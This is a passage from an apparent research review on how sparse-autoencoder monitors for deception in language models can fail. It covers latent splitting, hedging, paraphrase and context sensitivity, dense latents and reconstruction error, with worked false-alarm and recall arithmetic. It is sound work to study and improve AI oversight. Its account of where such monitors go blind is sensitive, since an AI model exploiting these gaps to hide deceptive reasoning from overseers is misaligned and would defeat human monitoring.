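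Absorption leaves a general latent that fails to fire on some examples of its concept, whereas splitting may leave no general latent. Splitting is easier to notice, because a latent that fires only on commas is hard to mistake for a general punctuation latent. But a monitor will have difficulty finding all the latents that a concept has been split into.

### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues found two latents in a layer 0 SAE for Gemma 2 2B (width about 16,000, L0 of 105) that matched their linear probe for the letter L. Latent 7112 activated on tokens starting with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens starting with an upper-case "L".

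To count such splits automatically, they used a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that can use only $k$ latents. They first trained a classifier on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. For each $k$ from 1 to 15, they then kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained a new classifier on those alone. As in their absorption measure, an additional latent counts as another part of the concept if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Between $k=1$ and $k=2$, the score jumped for L but hardly changed for N. Splits were more common in SAEs with a low L0.

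The threshold of 0.03 works for splits like the one for L, which raise F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, but it is too high to detect latents for rare parts of a concept. Suppose the latents found so far catch 90 percent of cases with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.947. Another latent that catches a further 2 percent, also with no false alarms, raises the score only to 0.958, a gain of about 0.01. If one kind of deception made up 2 percent of the labelled lies, the test would therefore miss its latent, even if that latent caught every example.

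### Why wider dictionaries split concepts

Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a parent latent and a child latent, which leaves two options. In splitting, the dictionary replaces the "dog" latent with one latent for each breed, so that no two of them are active together. In absorption, it keeps a "dog" latent that is active only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the parts is "none of the others".

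The sparsity penalty also encourages splitting when neither concept is a child of the other. When two perpendicular concepts of equal strength occur together, one latent for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than two latents for its parts (about 1.41 instead of 2, by the same arithmetic as for absorption). A small dictionary has too few latents to cover every combination, so it has to rely on general ones. In a large dictionary, a latent for "lie about money" could replace the separate latents for "lie" and "about money".

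In the idealised SAE that Dorrell analyses, splitting ends only when every activation can be rebuilt from a single latent. Activations that lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant term can share a latent, even if their distances from it differ, and those very close to it need none. On artificial data shaped like a two-dimensional cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Language model activations vary in many ways at once, so reaching this end point would probably take far more latents than is practical. The limits of a real encoder may also stop splitting earlier.

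Experiments give mixed evidence on whether splitting stops in practice. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs of increasing width on a small network that had learned three simple logical tasks. The estimated number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity coefficient was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when the coefficient was 0.01.

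In language models, which have far more concepts, the growth seems to continue. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports this for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations. As dictionary size increased from 4,000 to 32,000, the number of latents active at least once per million tokens grew almost in proportion, and a further analysis attributed this growth to splitting rather than new concepts. With the paper's preferred method, which decomposes the model's parameters instead of its activations, the number of components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 regardless of capacity.

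Changing SAE training may also help. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty when latents with similar directions are active within the same batch of inputs. They report less splitting and absorption, with no loss in reconstruction quality.

### Separate cases and shared strength

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as replacing a broad latent with narrower ones that together cover the same inputs and hardly overlap. If a punctuation latent splits into separate latents for commas, question marks and so on, each mark still activates one latent at full strength, so a monitor that tracks all of them loses no signal.

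A larger dictionary can also rebuild a concept from several latents that are active at the same time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that each latent then carries only a fraction of the concept. Suppose four latents with the same direction share a concept equally. When the concept is at full strength, each latent has a value of 0.25, so a monitor that raises an alarm when any one of them exceeds 0.5 will miss the concept even though it checks all four. Summing their values would catch it, but the sum would also include weak activity on harmless text.

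Refusal, a safety-relevant concept, seems to be spread over several latents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ten latents that recur across different settings in which models refuse, with labels that include harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation. Splitting would produce this pattern, but the model itself may instead have several related concepts. Deception seems likely to split too, given how many topics people lie about, but this is an inference from cases like refusal.

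### Latents that miss text of their own kind

A monitor that tracks every latent for a concept can still miss the concept if those latents are unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested what they call a latent's sensitivity, which is how often it is active on text that closely resembles the text it normally responds to.

For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They gave these to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten similar texts. They left out the latent's automatically generated label because, in early trials, labels made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the labels were too general. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

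A low score could mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents, they judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the real examples and only one unrelated. They judged genuine examples indistinguishable 83 percent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the 62 texts were good imitations that should have activated their latents.

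The researchers looked at 1,347 latents in a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, all with automatic labels that predicted their activity accurately. Most did well on the new texts, but 82 were active on no more than half of them, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. An operator choosing latents for a monitor could not have identified these 82 from their labels.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. The same trend appeared in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs.

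These averages leave out many latents. The researchers dropped any latent with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and any that was often inactive on shortened versions of its examples. These filters removed 51 percent of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79 percent at a width of one million. A deception latent could easily be rare enough to be dropped.

A latent can also have high sensitivity but low recall, because sensitivity is measured only against the latent's own kind of example. A latent for false financial statements could have perfect sensitivity and still miss every other kind of lie. If such statements make up a fifth of all lies and the latent has a sensitivity of 0.86, it catches about 17 percent of all lies (0.2 × 0.86). An operator who found and watched five such latents, each covering a different fifth, would catch 86 percent.

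### Rewording and added context

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to compete for one of $k$ places. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average sensitivity of rare latents (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs) fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the width rose from 3,072 to 12,288 and $k$ from 32 to 128. The average for latents active on at least half of inputs fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

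To find out which of the two changes was responsible, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. The sensitivity of rare latents, averaged over the widths, fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.591 at $k=64$ and 0.497 at $k=128$. Averaged over $k$, it was between 0.570 and 0.589 at all three widths.

The reason seems to be that many latents score close to the cutoff. The last latent selected and the first one excluded had almost equal scores on 10 percent of inputs at $k=32$ and on 54 percent at $k=128$. A slight change in wording can then reorder them. One rare latent ranked 128th at $k=128$ on the original text, just making the cutoff, and fell to 155th on a paraphrase. Across all latents, those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time and those furthest from it 0.6 percent.

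This appears to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rose with L0. The results probably differ because Tian and colleagues used mostly examples of strong activity, whereas Huang and colleagues counted a latent as active however weak it was, and a larger $k$ lets in more weak latents. Huang and colleagues' result means that weak activity in a rare latent is a poor basis for an alarm, because it may vanish when the model words the same lie differently. It does not mean that a monitor with a small $k$ would catch more, since raising $k$ with a fixed encoder can only add active latents.

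Huang and colleagues also tried a repair called pairwise rank stabilization. During training, the SAE processes a text and a paraphrase of it. An extra loss term penalises any latent that was active on the text unless its score on the paraphrase exceeds those of the latents just below the cutoff by a set margin. On 856 texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888.

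Even after the repair, rare latents were inactive on about 45 percent of paraphrases. The method raised sensitivity by only 1.7 points on another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and lowered it by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. Some of the remaining misses may be correct, since a latent that responds to a particular word should be inactive when a paraphrase removes that word. The tests averaged each text's activations into a single vector before encoding it, so a monitor that processes one token at a time might behave differently.

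Adding irrelevant context to a prompt or changing its format can shift an SAE's latents more than small edits to its words and punctuation do. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared these changes on 1,000 prompts and found this pattern in all 27 SAEs they tested. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) likewise describes a mismatch between how much an edit changes a text's meaning and how much it changes the set of active latents.

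Mei and Ma then trained latent classifiers on a dataset of safety-related prompts and tested them on altered versions of other prompts. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of alteration, but 4.2 to 9.5 percent of the classifiers' decisions changed. Resetting about 20 latents to their values on the original prompt corrected 72 percent of the errors. The activations change along with the prompt, so a linear probe might have made some of the same errors. Still, the experiment suggests that an SAE-based monitor's recall on plain requests may not hold when the same requests arrive inside a long document or an unusual format.

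### Hedging: the opposite fault

A narrower dictionary would reduce splitting, but it would introduce hedging, where a single latent mixes several correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this tends to happen when a dictionary has too few latents for all the model's concepts.

The simplest case has one latent and two concepts. Suppose the parent occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs and together with its child in 10 percent, always at a strength of 1. Let the latent's direction be $\cos\theta\,v_P + \sin\theta\,v_C$, where $v_P$ and $v_C$ are the perpendicular directions of the parent and the child. If the encoder and decoder share this direction, the average squared error is

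$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent for the parent alone has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.100. The lowest error is 0.070, at an angle of about 17 degrees, so training mixes part of the child into the latent. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it does not make the latent active more often.

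Hedging can also occur between concepts that have no hierarchical relationship. If two concepts tend to occur together, the latent for one may take on some of the other and activate when only the other is present, which would cause false alarms in a monitor. If two concepts tend to occur apart, the latent for one takes on a negative amount of the other. For example, if the text used to train an SAE rarely combined deception with technical writing, the deception latent might activate more weakly on a lie in a technical report than on the same lie in a casual message, and the monitor could miss it.

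To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the content that the new latents represent. In one case, an older latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to style sheets, lost content to a new latent for style sheets. Hedging was by far the worst at widths of 4,096 and below. It was much lower in wider SAEs but still present at 65,536, the widest they tested.

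Latents in a narrow dictionary therefore mix concepts (hedging), while those in a wide one cover only fragments of them. An operator can't avoid both problems by choosing a width in between, because the ranges of widths where they occur overlap. At a width of 16,000, the letter L had already split and hedging was still present.

Matryoshka SAEs can suffer from both absorption and hedging, since their smallest parts are in effect narrow dictionaries. For hierarchical concepts, absorption subtracts the child from the parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the parts of a Matryoshka SAE so that these effects roughly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each part about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one worked better on several measures, including splitting, than equal weights or an ordinary SAE. A single set of weights can't balance every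 pair of concepts, so some absorption and hedging remain.

### The cost of watching many latents

Suppose a dictionary has split deception into 50 latents, and each has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on harmless responses. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless response is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9 percent. The errors of real latents probably overlap, because a short story about a swindler might activate several of them at once. With complete overlap the combined rate would be only 0.1 percent, and with none it would be 5 percent.

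Watching fewer latents lowers the false-positive rate but also the recall. The table assumes that each latent catches every lie of its own kind and no others. The third column gives the recall when the second most common kind of lie is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The operator watches the latents for the most common kinds first.

| Latents watched | Recall if all kinds are equally common | Recall if some kinds are more common | False-positive rate |
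|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 40% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 4.9% |

In the earlier example of a million responses containing 100 lies, watching all 50 latents would produce about 49,000 false alarms. If some kinds of lie are more common than others, the latent for the most common kind catches 22 lies and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Adding the fiftieth latent, for the rarest kind, raises about 950 more false alarms and catches less than half a lie on average. An operator with limited staff would be tempted to drop the latents for rare kinds of deception, but a rare kind may well be the most dangerous.

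The other way to reduce false alarms is to raise the thresholds. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 1 percent, each of the 50 latents could flag only about 0.02 percent of harmless responses. By Gao's formula, certifying that rate for a single latent would take about 15,000 harmless responses. Higher thresholds also miss more weak cases, which matters most when a concept's strength is split across several latents.

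Splitting is harmless when the operator finds every part, watches all of them and can tolerate the combined false alarms. The upper-case and lower-case L latents meet these conditions easily, and Chanin and colleagues do not think such splits are necessarily a problem. Splitting can even help a monitor with a narrow purpose. An accounting firm that cares only about false financial statements could watch only the latent that tracks them and avoid the false alarms of the other 49.

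For deception in general, the first condition is the hardest to meet. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might lie, so an operator who has found 50 parts cannot tell whether others remain. Comparing dictionaries of several widths may reveal some of the missing parts.

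## Dense latents: signals active too often to stand out

A dense latent is active on more than about 10 percent of tokens. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a dense latent was active would raise too many alarms to be useful, so an operator has good reason to ignore these latents. But the monitor would then miss any important information they represent.

Dense latents are few, but they make up a large share of the latents active on any one token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their counts imply that roughly 100 of the 16,384 latents at layer 25, the last layer, are dense. Each is active on at least one token in ten, so on average at least ten are active on each token.

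### Training artifact or real signal

Researchers used to suspect that dense latents were a by-product of training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes pairs of dense latents in GPT-2 with almost opposite decoder directions, in which the less dense latent always seemed uninterpretable. The paper suggests that training might have gone wrong, and that the less dense latent might have been cancelling spurious activity in the other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) says that the company's researchers had often assumed dense activity was noise.

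The other view is that some directions in the model's activations carry information on nearly every token, and the SAE needs dense latents to reconstruct them. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 by removing the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

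So the dense latents come from something in the activations, but the experiment can't show whether that something is a concept.

The opposite pairs have a simple explanation. Suppose the model stores a quantity $s$, which can be positive or negative, along a direction $u$. Latents in most SAEs cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two of them:

$$s\,u = \max(s,0)\,u + \max(-s,0)\,(-u)$$

Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens were paired with a latent that pointed in nearly the opposite direction in both the encoder and the decoder. The pairs disappeared in SAEs that allowed latents to take negative values. Dorrell derives the same pattern for an idealised SAE that encodes a single number. The optimal SAE uses one latent if the number is usually zero and two opposite latents if it usually isn't.

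The two views are partly compatible. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different starting points learn the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this can happen along a single direction. In the middle layers of ten language models, a few extremely large activation values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. An SAE can rebuild this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. TopK training doesn't favor either solution, so each run produces a different set of latents. Not all of these latents are dense (in the Llama models they are active almost only at the first token), but they show that a direction can be real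 even if the choice of latents that rebuild it is arbitrary.

This matters if a concept lies in the dense subspace. Suppose the model has two dense concepts with directions $p$ and $q$, and the SAE learns latents along $p+q$ and $p-q$ instead. Neither latent has a clear meaning, but a classifier could recover each concept by combining both latents with those pointing in the opposite directions. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may mix concepts this way because they are so often active together that the sparsity constraint does little to separate them.

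### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes, using an automated test for each:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Mostly early layers; position in the whole text, all layers |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Early layers |
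| Context-binding | Whichever idea is current in the text | Middle layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect which token comes next | Last layers |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Many layers |

Together these classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Anthropic's researchers found plausible meanings for six of the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of several layers at once. Many of the six related to grammar or punctuation. Because the transcoder had 30 million latents, the researchers were surprised that splitting had not broken up the dense ones.

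Most of these classes have no obvious connection with deception. The context-binding and nullspace latents are worth examining more closely, because the usual ways of interpreting a latent fail on them.

### Context-binding latents

Some dense latents in the middle layers are active on many consecutive tokens, and what they respond to seems to change from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 at layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, on the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 was active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

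To test whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. The model then continued each text normally, with its activations pushed towards the first latent's direction, and with them pushed towards the second's. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear. For several pairs, when the push changed the verdict, it usually shifted it towards the intended latent.

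For 7541 and 2009, the judge answered "unclear" in 4.3 percent of cases when the phrases came from the same text and in 71.1 percent when they came from other texts. Ten other pairs gave similar results, with 2 to 5 percent unclear for phrases from the same text and 53 to 80 percent for phrases from other texts. These were the pairs that responded best to steering, so they are not typical of dense latents.

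Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work as registers that mark the current idea in a text and have no fixed meaning. The researchers can't rule out that each direction instead has one meaning too abstract to describe.

### Nullspace latents

After the last layer, the model multiplies its activation by a matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get a score for every possible next token. The directions that have almost no effect on these scores make up the matrix's approximate nullspace. Sun and colleagues measured the share of each layer 25 latent's encoder that lay in the ten directions with the least effect. This share was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of latents. Of the remaining 0.4 percent, three quarters were dense, and these made up 40 percent of all dense latents in the SAE.

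A direction that barely affects the scores can still affect how certain the model is. Before the multiplication, the model divides the activation by a measure of its length. Let $a$ be the part of the activation that affects the scores and $n$ a perpendicular part in the nullspace. Leaving out constants and learned weights, the scores are

$$\frac{W_U\,(a+n)}{\lVert a+n \rVert} \approx \frac{W_U\,a}{\sqrt{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}}$$

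A larger $n$ therefore shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens and raises the entropy. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 percent. Halving the scores reduces it to 73 percent.

One pair, latents 13748 and 14325, was strongly correlated with the model's entropy. Removing this pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held the length division fixed. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to control its certainty. Other nullspace latents had hardly any effect.

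A model can lie with confidence or be honestly unsure, so an entropy signal is not a deception signal. But these latents show that a latent can have a measurable function that nobody would guess from the text that activates it. The tokens that a latent makes more likely, another common source of labels, don't help either, because for nullspace latents they are mostly odd tokens that the model rarely saw in training.

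### How a monitor could pass over a dense latent

If a model represented deception in its dense subspace, an operator searching the automatic labels would probably not find it. Sun and colleagues had Gemini describe latent 7541 several times, from five examples each time. When the examples came from one text, the descriptions were specific, such as childhood trauma or a particular rock band. When the examples came from different texts, the descriptions were more general, closer to "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Automatic labels normally draw on examples from many texts, so they would tend to be general too.

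Labels of dense latents can also be specific and wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found latents for Llama 3.1 that were active on more than 90 percent of tokens. One latent's label mentioned accountability and oversight in institutions, and another's mentioned climate change. An operator looking for latents about evading oversight might well pick the first.

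Or the operator might screen out dense latents before reading any labels, as researchers do to save effort. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band and concentrated on less active ones. *ConceptGuard* (2025), a system for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training, classes latents as "junk" if they respond mainly to common function words, punctuation or boilerplate. Both choices are sensible for producing a list of readable latents, but an operator who makes them when building a monitor is assuming that no dense latent represents anything dangerous.

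Even if the latent survives all this, it is useless to a monitor that only checks whether it is active. Suppose it is active on 30 percent of harmless tokens, and the monitor raises an alarm if it is active anywhere in a 200-token response. If tokens were independent, a harmless response would avoid an alarm with probability $0.7^{200}$, or about one in $10^{31}$. Independence is a poor assumption for context-binding latents, which are active in long runs. But even if the response consisted of only four independent blocks of 50 tokens, with the latent either active or silent throughout each block, the monitor would flag $1-0.7^4$, or 76 percent, of harmless responses.

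### Using the latent's value

A dense latent can still separate lies from honest text if its value is unusually high during a lie. Suppose the quantity $s$ behind the latent follows a normal distribution on harmless tokens, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The latent is active when $s$ is above 0.52, which happens on 30 percent of harmless tokens. Suppose lying raises $s$ by 3, and ten of the 200 tokens in a deceptive response are deceptive. The table gives the results for an alarm based on the highest value in a response, and it assumes that tokens are independent. Recall counts only alarms on the deceptive tokens.

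| Alarm threshold | Harmless responses flagged | Recall on deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (any activity) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 24% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 21% |

The latent is worthless under the on-off rule but fairly good with a threshold of 4, provided lying raises $s$ enough. If lying raised $s$ by only 1, that threshold would catch about 1 percent of deceptive responses.

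The monitor also has to track the correct latent in the pair. If lying lowers $s$, the latent turns off and its partner becomes active. Subtracting the partner's value from the latent's gives a score that can move in either direction. A classifier trained on the latents can learn this subtraction from labelled examples, and a linear probe reads $s$ from the activation without needing the pair. Dense latents are therefore mostly a problem for monitors that check only whether a latent is active, or that discard dense latents beforehand.

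### A persistent state

Deception might produce a dense latent if it lasts for a whole conversation, as when a model keeps up a false role. The latent could then be active on every token the model writes in that role.

A latent that was active throughout every conversation in which the model had a false role would not necessarily be dense in the usual sense. Researchers measure density over a large sample of ordinary text, and if one conversation in a thousand involved a false role, the latent would be active on about 0.1 percent of tokens. It would pass a frequency filter and work well with a rule that checks only whether it is active. The filter would remove it only if the operator measured frequency on text where false roles were common, such as the output of a model that had one in most of its conversations. The operator would then have no harmless baseline for that model and would need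 one from an earlier version or another source.

A persistent state could be truly dense if it were one end of a scale that always applies, such as the scale from speaking as itself to speaking as a character. Fiction, quotation and ordinary politeness would then also move the value, so the monitor would have to look for extreme values or for moderate ones that last. Averaging over tokens would help it find the moderate ones.

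Some dense latents stay active over large blocks of text, as the workshop paper reports, but nobody seems to have linked any of them to a false role.

### A general register

A register would be harder to monitor. If latent 7541 marks the current idea, a high value might indicate a cover story in one conversation and a casino in the next. No threshold or linear probe along that direction would work in both conversations, because the direction has no fixed link to deception.

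But a register can't hide a concept on its own. Its value is a single number, which can't specify a casino, a press conference and a cover story all at once. The content has to be somewhere else in the activations, perhaps at the earlier tokens where the idea first came up. If the model represents the cover story as deceptive there, a monitor that reads the whole conversation could still find it. The risk is greater for a monitor that reads only the latest tokens, where the register might be the only trace of the idea. This reasoning is based on one experiment with a small model, and nobody has tested it on lies.

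No published study appears to have found deception or harm in a dense latent, so it remains possible but unproven that monitors miss these concepts because dense latents carry them. Sun and colleagues did not test for deception or harmful intent. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares lie detectors trained on SAE latents with others trained on activations, but it doesn't test dense latents separately, so we can't tell whether they contributed to the results.

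### Penalising dense latents

Some developers now prevent dense latents from forming in the first place. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that a penalty on L0 depends only on the sum of the latents' frequencies. One latent active on 30 percent of tokens costs as much as thirty that are each active on 1 percent. They added a quadratic term. If $f_j$ is the frequency of latent $j$ and $f_0$ sets the scale at which the new term takes over, the penalty is proportional to

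$$\sum_j \left( f_j + \frac{f_j^2}{f_0} \right)$$

With $f_0 = 0.1$, the single dense latent now costs 1.2 and the thirty sparse ones cost 0.33 in total.

In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, this removed most of the dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. The labels also tended to predict activity better when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it was active. Without that weighting, an SAE can get an excellent average score from thousands of interpretable but rarely active latents, even if a few uninterpretable dense ones do most of the reconstruction.

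Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the change was an improvement. Their main worry, illustrated by the arithmetic above, was that an SAE can lower the penalty by splitting one dense latent into many sparser ones, which may be just as hard to interpret. They had not tested the new SAEs on steering or probing.

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the penalty for its next public collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that an aggressive setting eliminated all latents with frequencies above 10 percent, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that all the models in the collection had a frequency penalty. The evaluations cover reconstruction, frequency and label quality, but not what happened to the information in the missing latents. It could be in groups of sparser latents, or the SAE may no longer capture it.

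No study from 2026 seems to have traced it either, though an experiment by Delisle and Tan comes close. They added a penalty on the latents' values, not their frequencies, to a TopK SAE for GPT-2. The signal spread over many more latents, with the number that pointed partly along the dominant direction rising from 65 to 1,307. Yet the usual measures of an SAE's quality hardly changed, as L0 and the reconstruction error outside that direction moved by less than 1 percent. The penalty also had a real benefit, since it made the latents much more consistent between training runs.

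They prefer to remove the dominant direction before the SAE encodes the activation and add it back after decoding. A monitor that read only the latents would then miss that direction. The operator could easily record the activation's component along it separately, since that is a single number per token.

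## Reconstruction error: what the dictionary leaves out

Delisle and Tan kept one direction out of their SAE on purpose. Every SAE also unintentionally leaves out part of the activation, because it has too few latents to rebuild everything exactly. A concept in that part may not activate any latent, so a monitor that reads only latents could miss it.

### Why rare concepts come last

Training tends to spend an SAE's limited supply of latents on common concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why with a simple model. Suppose concepts have perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present at a strength of 1. Whenever a concept without a latent occurs, it adds 1 to the squared error. A concept with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. If concept $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$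 of tokens, a latent for it lowers the average loss by

$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

The best use of $N$ latents is therefore to cover the $N$ most common concepts. Real concepts also differ in strength, and a concept of strength $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared error when no latent covers it. If we ignore the penalty, a concept ten times rarer than another has to be about 3.2 times as strong for its latent to reduce the error as much.

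In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had already seen this order in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on it and searched for latents representing individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase that mentioned it, had Claude describe the five most active latents, and asked a person whether any description identified that concept specifically.

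Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. In each SAE, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

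Two months later, Anthropic published a note that compared such rare concepts to dark matter. Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners in San Francisco, but the dictionary had latents only for some of the city's neighbourhoods, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many concepts as the dictionary had latents. Very rare concepts might even be the majority, and those below some frequency might be practically impossible to find. The note adds that rare concepts are less important because they are uncommon, which is fair when explaining a model's typical behaviour but not when monitoring for deception, where the purpose is to catch uncommon behaviour.

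A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Latents for false statements and for attempts to persuade might similarly identify some lies. A classifier trained on latents could learn such a combination from labelled examples, but an operator searching the latents' automatic labels for "deception" would find nothing.

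A wider dictionary may also cover fewer new concepts than its size suggests. Some concepts occupy several dimensions, such as the circles for days and months, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which extra latents kept lowering the loss this way for only the most common concept. The SAE covered just 3 million concepts because almost all the other latents went to the common one. The researchers could not determine whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the strength of their artificial concepts vary as well as the direction, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss, so the problem may not arise in practice.

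### Concepts from chat and agent work

Whether a latent is worthwhile depends on how frequently its concept occurs in the SAE's own training text, which often comes from web pages. If the concept never occurs there, its frequency $p_i$ is zero and a latent for it does not reduce the training loss, however strongly the model represents the concept elsewhere.

A model working as an assistant or agent may represent things that rarely appear on web pages, such as "the user can't see this file" or "this task looks like a test". Web pages contain plenty of lies, but people and fictional characters tell most of them. A dictionary trained on web pages could therefore have a latent for a swindler in a novel but none for an assistant that misreports its own work. This inference may be wrong, because if the model represents both kinds of deception along the same direction, the latent for the swindler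 might also cover the assistant.

Adding some chat to the dictionary's training text would help, but a small share may not be enough. Suppose 10 percent of the text is chat, and a concept occurs on one in 10,000 chat tokens and nowhere else. It then occurs on one in 100,000 tokens overall. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 16,000 latents would probably lack a latent for it, and one with 131,000 would probably have one. With only 1 percent chat, even the larger dictionary would probably lack it. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text very similar to the model's own training text, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's mattered more.

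### A test with known concepts

Nobody can count the concepts a dictionary misses in a real language model, because there is no complete list of the model's concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead counted missing concepts in artificial activations, where every concept was known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as concepts and built each activation from about 20 of them. The most common concept occurred in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the total number of concepts and the approximate number in each activation.

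The TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71 percent of the variance, meaning that their average squared error was about 29 percent of the activations' average squared distance from their mean. Yet TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most common.

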